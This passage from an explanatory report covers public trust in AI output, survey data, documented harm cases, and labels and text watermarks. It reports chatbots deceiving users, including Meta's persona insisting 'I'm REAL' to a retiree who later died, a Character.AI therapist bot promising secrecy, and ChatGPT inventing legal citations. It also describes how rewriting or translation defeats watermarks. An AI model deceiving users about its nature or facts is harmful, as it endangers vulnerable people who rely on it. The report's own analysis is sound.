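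Critics objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" the experiment was unethical. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning.

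The critics have the stronger case. An important question doesn't entitle researchers to put strangers at risk to answer it, and anyone who confided in the supposed survivor did so under a false impression. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish, so the figures quoted most often from the experiment come from a withdrawn draft.

### Readers who suspect AI authorship

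In the Zurich experiment, the researchers knew which comments came from AI, and the readers apparently didn't notice. Some readers who review books do suspect AI, but there is no reliable record of who wrote the books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, with instructions to ignore reviews that mentioned AI only because the book was about it.

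Overall, 4.4% of the reviews expressed such a suspicion. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but this was only 13 of 37 critical reviews. Gardening came second with 5.7%. Dibia deliberately collected reviews with low ratings, and Amazon first lists the reviews that readers find most helpful, so these figures are shares of the most prominent complaints about bestsellers. The share among all reviews would probably be much lower.

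Some reviewers used "AI-generated" mainly as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others gave evidence, and several readers of the same book might independently report that it contained pasted ChatGPT answers or that its author did not seem to exist. Suspicions backed by such evidence are more likely to be correct, because they don't depend on recognising AI writing by its style, which most readers can't do. They mostly concerned a few self-published books about generative AI. Readers of these books may also be unusually good at recognising chatbot text, like the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study, or quicker to blame AI because they have just been reading about it.

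A book's average rating can hide these complaints. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews said that AI had written it. Many satisfied readers may have thought a human wrote it, or may not have cared. Reviews are unlikely to show this, because a reader who never wondered who wrote a book has no reason to mention it.

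## Surveys of what people believe about AI

Unlike a collection of book reviews, a survey lets researchers ask a sample of a whole population the same question, including people who have never wondered whether AI wrote what they read.

### Confidence in telling AI from human work

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults how confident they were that they could tell whether pictures, video and text "were made by artificial intelligence (AI) or made by people". While 76% said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell, only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could.

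This low confidence fits most people's poor results in the experiments. But Pew did not test anyone's ability, so the confident 12% may include both expert readers and people as overconfident as the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study.

About six weeks later, in a nearly identical question, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how confident they were that they could tell whether content "(text, images, or video) was generated by AI".

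| Answer | Pew, June 2025 | Verasight, July–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 3% | Not offered |
| Very confident | 9% | 16% |
| Somewhat confident | 35% | 41% |
| Not too confident (Pew) or not very confident (Verasight) | 35% | 21% |
| Not at all confident | 18% | 12% |
| Not sure | Not offered | 10% |

Pew Research Center wrote that most Americans "don't have much confidence" in their ability to detect AI content, while Verasight published its result under the title *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*. Part of the disagreement is about whether "somewhat confident" counts as confident. If it counts in both surveys, the totals still differ, at 47% for Pew and 57% for Verasight.

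The "not sure" option can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who chose it had instead picked one of the two lowest answers, 44% would have lacked confidence, still well below Pew's 53%. The position of "somewhat" may also matter, because people often choose an answer partly by its place on the scale. It was the middle of Pew's five answers but the second highest of Verasight's four. Pew also asked on the same screen how important it was to be able to tell, and the two organisations recruited their participants differently. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of one sample.

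The answer scale also affects the result in Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, a survey of 1,000 adults in November 2025. The 71% who felt confident include the 26% of respondents who were only "somewhat confident". Without them, the figure is 45%.

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults, KFF (2026) found that 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. Two years earlier, KFF had found that 56% were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots in general. Growth in the use of chatbots for health explains little of this change. Monthly use rose by 12 percentage points, and the share who are confident is 18 points higher among users than among other people, so the growth would raise the overall share by only about 2 points. The rest could be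 a real change in attitudes or an effect of asking only about health.

### Trust in answers about news and health

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries about news for its yearly Digital News Report. The 2026 edition includes *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*. *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a separate survey by the institute, covered about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in June and July 2025.

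On health, KFF (2026) asked 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 whether they trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable information. Pew asked 5,111 American adults about their sources of health information in October 2025. Americans see health care providers as more accurate than other sources, according to Pew's report on that survey, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026). Healthcare Dive gives the Pew survey's figure for chatbots.

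| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | General population, many countries | Trust in news from AI chatbots | 20% |
| | Chatbot users | The same | 44% |
| | Non-users | The same | 17% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | General population, six countries | Trust in ChatGPT | 29% |
| | People who had seen AI answers in search results | Trust in those answers | 50% |
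| KFF, early 2026 | Americans who used AI for physical health | Trust in its health information | 69% |
| | Americans who did not | The same | 18% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Americans who get health information from chatbots | "Extremely or very accurate" | 18% |

The low figure for news mostly reflects the answers of people who don't get news from a chatbot, because only about 10% of people do in a given week.

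The figures of 69% and 18% for American health users are compatible because the questions set different standards. Someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right could trust it "a fair amount" without calling it "very accurate". The same pattern appears in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which covers 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful, but Pew Research Center's *About half of chatbot health users say the information they get* reports that only about half found it really helpful.

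None of these figures measures over-trust, because a lot of trust in a chatbot may be justified for common colds, while even a little may be too much for chest pain.

Trust varies between countries. In most of the six countries in the 2025 Reuters survey, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it, but not in the United Kingdom. People in Argentina and Japan were generally more positive about AI than those in the other four countries. Although Argentines were among the most positive, they were also the most likely to suspect that news outlets had used AI without labelling it, with 30% saying they often or always suspected this, compared with 17% of Americans and about 10% of people in Japan and the European countries. These comparisons are rough because the samples came from online panels, which include too few people who are poorer, older or rarely online.

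### How often people say they check

In the 2025 Reuters survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links to the sources. Another 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they were more careful about health and politics, using the AI answer as a starting point before looking elsewhere.

In the 2026 report, 4% of people across 27 countries said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of people in those countries used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% amounts to nearly half of those users. The national figures, such as 1% in the United Kingdom and 8% in South Korea, also partly reflect how many people use chatbots.

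Of the chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail. As a group, they were more likely than search or social media users to want to verify the news or learn about its source, which suggests that some doubted what they had read.

KFF asked people who had consulted AI about their health whether they had seen a professional afterward. Of those who had used it for physical health, 58% had, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Adults under 30 seem less careful about physical health, since KFF's figures imply that about 58% of users in this age group did not follow up, compared with 42% of all users. For mental health, young users were as likely to follow up as other users, but a larger share of all young adults consulted AI without following up because more of them used it.

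Seeing a doctor is a poor measure of whether people check what a chatbot tells them, however. A patient may already have had an appointment booked and never mentioned the chatbot, and someone who asked about a mild cold had no need to go. In its May poll, KFF suggested that few people check information because they may be confident they can spot what is false, but the poll's questions about checking were about social media.

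Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% of workers said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure doesn't distinguish people who occasionally skip checking from people who never check.

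All of these figures depend on respondents' memory and honesty. People know they are supposed to check, so they probably overstate how often they do. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that its respondents may overestimate or underestimate how often they click. Only a record of what they opened could correct the figures.

### Why people follow answers they say they distrust

Some of the people who distrust AI still use it. In the Melbourne study, 66% of people used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI was a regular user, at least 20% of all respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Melbourne Business School's *The Australian Story* reports that half of people in Australia use AI regularly but that trust in it is low.

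People may have different tasks in mind when they answer questions about trusting AI and about accepting its help. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 54% of Americans said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, and 13% said it would. But 73% were willing to let it help with daily tasks at least a little. Someone can let a chatbot plan dinner but refuse to let it choose a surgeon without contradicting themselves. Questions in between, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, are more difficult. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all adults, had used one for medical advice.

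Convenience can also lead people to use chatbots whose accuracy they doubt. Only 18% of those who got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, but nearly half found chatbots very convenient. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said speed was a major reason they asked AI about health, while 18% said a major reason was that they believed it was as reliable as a health care provider. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Without a chatbot, they may get no advice at all, so following a source they half trust may be sensible.

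A general opinion of chatbots also does little to help people judge a particular answer. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly thought they could tell true information from false. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were barely more confident in a model's right answers than in its wrong ones. Someone can therefore think chatbots often make mistakes and still follow a wrong answer, because she believes she would have noticed the mistake.

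People may also be wrong about what influences them. In a Pew survey, 56% of Americans said that if they learned a lot from a news article and then found out AI had written it, they would feel less confident about what they had learned. But when Cheng and colleagues studied advice on disputes, they found that people can trust an AI less than a person and still be swayed about as much.

Stated trust is still somewhat related to behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, participants who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. But surveys can't show whether trust leads to use. The large gap in trust between users and non-users could exist because good experiences build trust, because trusting people are quicker to try a chatbot, or because disappointed people stop using them. In Pew's February survey, 45% of non-users said that distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason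 for not using them, which supports the second explanation. More cited lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%). The Reuters Institute found that countries with more trust in chatbots for news also use them more, but this doesn't show whether trust leads to use either.

Asking people how chatbots affect them doesn't reliably measure the effects. Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their relationships with other people, and 72% said neither. But few people would notice a change as small as the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured. Similarly, 58% of users said chatbots helped them be better informed, but people also feel informed when what they learned is false.

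### Feelings and consciousness

In the best-known survey on AI consciousness, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having subjective experience, on a scale from 1 to 100. About two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

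That conclusion is much stronger than the answers support, because the two-thirds includes everyone who chose a number above the minimum. In the later survey by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 57% did so, but the median rating was only 6. These answers suggest that most people think ChatGPT may be conscious, but also that most think it is barely so, if at all.

A low number is also ambiguous. Someone who chooses 5 may think that ChatGPT has faint experience, or that there is a small chance it has any. Many AI researchers hold a view close to the second. A better survey would ask separately how likely a chatbot is to have any experience and how rich that experience would be, and would let people answer that they don't know.

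The difference between 67% and 57% is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but it doesn't show that belief in AI consciousness is falling, because the two studies had different participants and neither was large. Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence, because participants in the ten-country experiment gave their ratings just after a friendly chat.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it. A survey can't show whether use led to the belief or the belief led to use. But in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots slightly strengthened this belief, which suggests that use can be a cause.

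Far fewer people use chatbots for companionship than rate ChatGPT's capacity to feel above the minimum. In Pew's February survey, 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of American adults, said they used one for companionship. Many people who think ChatGPT might feel something apparently still use it to look things up.

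## Documented cases of harm

Courts, doctors and journalists have sometimes traced the events that led from a chatbot's answer to harm. Surveys of how many people say they check a chatbot's answers don't provide this detail. The cases with the firmest findings involve small sums of money and professional embarrassment for lawyers. Most of the cases about deaths are pending or settled lawsuits, in which no court has decided whether the families' allegations are true.

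### Air Canada's answer about refunds

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt believed this, bought full-price tickets and soon applied for a refund. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the airline had not made sure that the chatbot's answer matched it.

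In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy through its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

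The chatbot's part in this loss is clear. Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline admitted to "misleading words", and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. But the case is weak evidence about LLMs. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may have printed an answer that an employee had written. The case is also a poor example of overtrust, because Moffatt had no particular reason to doubt the answer.

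Ordinary human error can cause the same kind of loss. Based on the fares and taxes Rivers listed, Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages, but two errors in Rivers's arithmetic reduced the award by $20.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have much less excuse than airline passengers for not checking a chatbot's answers. In 2023, Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief with six invented citations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that would help, and it made some up. He believed it could not invent cases, and when he asked whether one of them was real, it answered that it was. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations.

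Mata's lawyers continued to stand by the decisions after Avianca's lawyers could not find them and the court had questioned them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Other lawyers repeated the mistake, although Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* having hoped that the publicity would protect them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It contained 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

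Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is unusually reliable because nearly every case in it rests on a judge's conclusion. To be included, a case must generally have a court or tribunal finding, or at least implying, that someone relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

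The consequences for lawyers vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers can lose their credibility and still win because they were right about the law. New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations also waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side, and may damage the reputations of the judges credited with the fake decisions.

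In these cases, the chatbot made up the decisions, but the people who filed them are responsible for doing so. Looking up a decision before citing it is a basic part of a lawyer's job, and a lawyer who filed a careless assistant's work unread would also be negligent. People who represent themselves have a better excuse, since they may not know where to look. Answers from specialist software also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

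### A poisoning after a question about salt

Doctors often have to rely on what a patient remembers, whereas court records usually include the false citation itself. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man with no history of psychiatric illness who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him in hospital against his will.

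The cause was bromide, once common in sedatives. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

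The laboratory results are strong evidence that bromide made him ill. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is much weaker because the doctors never saw the conversation. The man remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, but the report suggests the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT may have answered a chemistry question correctly, and he may have mistaken the answer for dietary advice.

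The doctors then asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride. It included bromide in its answer and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. A warning or that question might have protected the patient. He could have received a similar answer to the doctors', but their test cannot confirm this.

He had other reasons to experiment. He had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water and followed a diet so restrictive that he lacked several vitamins. He might have tried something risky without a chatbot, though perhaps not bromide. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a newspaper headline for sensationalising the case by blaming "dangerous ChatGPT advice". ChatGPT was likely a contributor, but not the only cause. No court examined the case. When Live Science asked OpenAI about it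 for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service.

### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, mistook a chatbot for a woman, whereas Moffatt, the lawyers and the man with bromide poisoning misjudged a chatbot's answers. In March 2025 he packed a bag to visit "Big sis Billie" in New York, believing she was a young woman he had met on Facebook Messenger. Billie was a chatbot persona created by Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events for Reuters from interviews with the family and the full transcript of the chats.

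In a transcript only about a thousand words long, the chatbot flirted with Wongbandue, professed feelings for him and proposed meeting in person. He asked several times whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL" and later gave him a street address and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train that evening, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

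Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI, but other parts of the design suggested it was human. The chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath the chatbot's name in small type, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, also stayed beside its picture. Its messages appeared in the same inbox as those from his family and friends. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that people are used to treating such inboxes as personal, which makes a chatbot there seem more human.

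Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules did not prohibit chatbots from telling users they were real people or suggesting meetings. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, the same persona was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

Illness helps explain why Wongbandue believed the chatbot. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. But the chatbot's false assurance also mattered, because he had doubts and asked whether it was real. A truthful answer might have kept him at home, as his daughter believes. With so many users, Meta could also expect some to be ill or confused.

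The fall was an accident that could have happened on the way to see a real friend. The transcript therefore suggests that the chatbot was largely to blame for his decision to travel, but less directly to blame for his death. These are a journalist's findings, and no court has tested them.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had talked to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Other families also sued, accusing the service of showing children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, early in 2026. As a result, no trial established what part the chatbot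 played in Setzer's death.

Character.AI had said that it prominently told users its characters were not real people. Such a notice may correct a user's belief that a chatbot is human, but it does little about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. After the lawsuits began, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. These changes show that such safeguards were possible, but they do not prove that the company was at fault.

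Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and a court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy is not evidence that the allegations are true, because lawsuits can ruin a company before any court rules on them, and Character.AI also faced much larger competitors.

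The sale of Character.AI users' conversations has exposed another possible misunderstanding, that what people tell a chatbot is confidential. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to stop the sale. The company has since said that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer, but other users' chat histories will. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Unlike a real therapist, the chatbot had no duty of confidentiality, and it had no control over the company's records, so anyone who believed the promise would have misjudged what they were talking to.

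*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints against OpenAI, filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented harmful products as safe. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent.

By December, 33 private suits against OpenAI were before one San Francisco judge, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

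In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count fits the family's account, but these words would come up often in any long discussion of Greek ethics. The full conversations would be much better evidence.

Other suits allege that people relied on bad medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine before she died. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another, in which a pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In both cases, a court would need to know what the person asked, what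 else they had been told, and whether prompt medical care would have changed the outcome.

A central legal question in the San Francisco suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because it put emotional intimacy before safety. Classifying ChatGPT as a product or a service would not establish whether it caused a particular death.

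Causation is especially hard to prove in cases of suicide, which usually has several causes. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so some users would die after such conversations even if the chatbot had no effect. A chatbot's bad response is a serious failure in itself, but a transcript of it cannot prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had responded well.

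Psychiatrists face a similar problem in determining whether chatbots cause delusions. In *You’re Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. They say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones that chatbots make worse. The patient in *Machine Madness* (2025) also had substance-induced psychosis, and the man in a lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder. Prior illness makes it less likely that the chatbot alone caused the delusions, but a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could still make it worse.

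### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Researchers collect such cases in incident databases, which differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database groups all reports of one event under a single incident. The bromide poisoning, for example, is one incident with five reports. An event with heavy press coverage therefore weighs more in a count of reports than in a count of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred.

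A database entry can make a case seem more certain than it is. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classes Wongbandue's death as an incident and calls it "a direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs. That phrase is too strong, since he died after a fall on the way to the station. The entry includes an AI-generated summary and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but someone who downloads only the classifications could easily miss both.

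People can also present allegations as facts when they repeat them. Jones writes that an MIT database "says" Character.AI chatbots engaged in predatory behaviour, but the entry's web address contains the word "allegedly".

Even perfectly classified cases would not show how often harm occurs. The number of cases in a database depends on three things:

reported cases = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

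Researchers want to know the rate of harm per use, but they usually know only the number of reported cases, which can be misleading. The cumulative total in Charlotin's database grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but the number of new cases per month only roughly doubled. NPR reported that nearly all of the first 206 cases had appeared since April 2025, or about 60 a month. The next 1,978 appeared at about 130 a month.

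That doubling could have happened without lawyers becoming more careless. If three times as many filings involved a chatbot and courts caught the same share of errors, the error rate per filing would have fallen by about a third. Charlotin told NPR he suspects there are many more cases than he has found, but nobody knows how many there are, or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

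Reporting also favours some harms over others. A death or a lawyer's humiliation makes news, while a tenant who loses a month's rent because of a chatbot's wrong answer probably tells only her friends. Harm from trusting chatbots too little is even less visible. If a patient ignores a chatbot's correct warning about chest pain and has a heart attack, the hospital will record the heart attack, but the ignored warning probably won't appear in an incident database.

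## Tests of labels, disclosure and watermarks

Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with the chatbot "Big sis Billie" opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but he still packed a bag to meet her. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on telling people where text and images come from. A company can display a visible notice, attach a signed record to a file, or hide a watermark in the content.

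### Notices, signed records and watermarks

A notice, also called a label or disclosure, is a visible or audible message, such as a line above a chat, a badge on a post or a sentence at the start of a phone call. It needs no special software, but it works only if people notice and understand it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) therefore list some notices as insufficient on their own, including vague ones, such as the word "assistant", and those that appear only in the terms and conditions.

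A signed record describes how a file was made. The main standard is C2PA. A camera or AI program computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, writes a record of how it made the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company attaches such records to image files that Claude produces. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is a real photograph.

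Some camera makers also use C2PA, so a photographer accused of using AI could point to the camera's signed record. Few other remedies help people whose work is mistaken for AI output.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

An LLM often has several good options for the next word. After "the weather today was cold and", for example, "grey" and "overcast" would both fit, and the software normally chooses between them at random. In a simple watermark, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to label half the vocabulary "green" at each step. When several words fit, it favours the green ones. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can repeat the labelling and count the green words.

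In unmarked text, about half of the words will be green by chance. If a text has n words and g of them are green, the test is:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-word count. For 130 green words in 200, z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would have that many.

| Text | Green words | z | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
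|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 words | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 words | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |

In the first three rows, 65% of the words are green, but this is strong evidence of a watermark only in the longest text. The last row assumes that half of the person's own words are green. Real editing can weaken the watermark more than this, because changing one word can also change whether the next one counts as green. Translation by a person, or by a program that doesn't add a watermark, replaces every word and removes the watermark.

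Factual text also carries less of a watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct word is "Mathematica", so the software can't hide part of the watermark in its choice of word. Computer code often has to be exact too, which limits the watermark in the same way.

According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that has marked Gemini's text since 2024. The method does not favour particular words overall. A key and the preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise settle the choice of each word. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise them.

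*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some critics think a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replies that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The critics have a point about watermarks that strongly favor green words, because these will sometimes pass over a better word. Their argument is weaker against a method that changes only the source of the randomness. When Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, the users' ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked answers.

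Checking for a good watermark leads to far fewer false accusations than relying on a human reader. If a university checked 800 essays that students had written without AI, and flagged only those with at least 130 green words in 200, it would almost certainly flag none, while one of Russell and colleagues' expert readers would flag about 26.

Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, so the watermark alone doesn't prove that someone had Claude write a text for them. A missing watermark also doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the text may be short, rewritten or from another company's model.

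Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature even if Claude only cleans up, translates or formats them. This is unlikely after light proofreading, because nearly all of the words are still the writer's. But the warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word. A student who wrote an essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it could not use the watermark to prove that the argument was her own.

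### What labels change

Readers can't see watermarks, so most experiments test visible labels. These labels affect belief, but they can reduce belief in true content as well as false content.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Whether a text argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people rated identical texts as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. Short stories were also rated lower when labelled as ChatGPT's.

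A label's effect depends on its wording. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and warnings that a post could mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. This makes sense if people share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, since neither reason depends on who made it.

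By contrast, Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. Both claims may be true, because what people in an experiment say they would do can differ from what they do on their phones, and a label could matter more for a holiday photograph than for a political joke.

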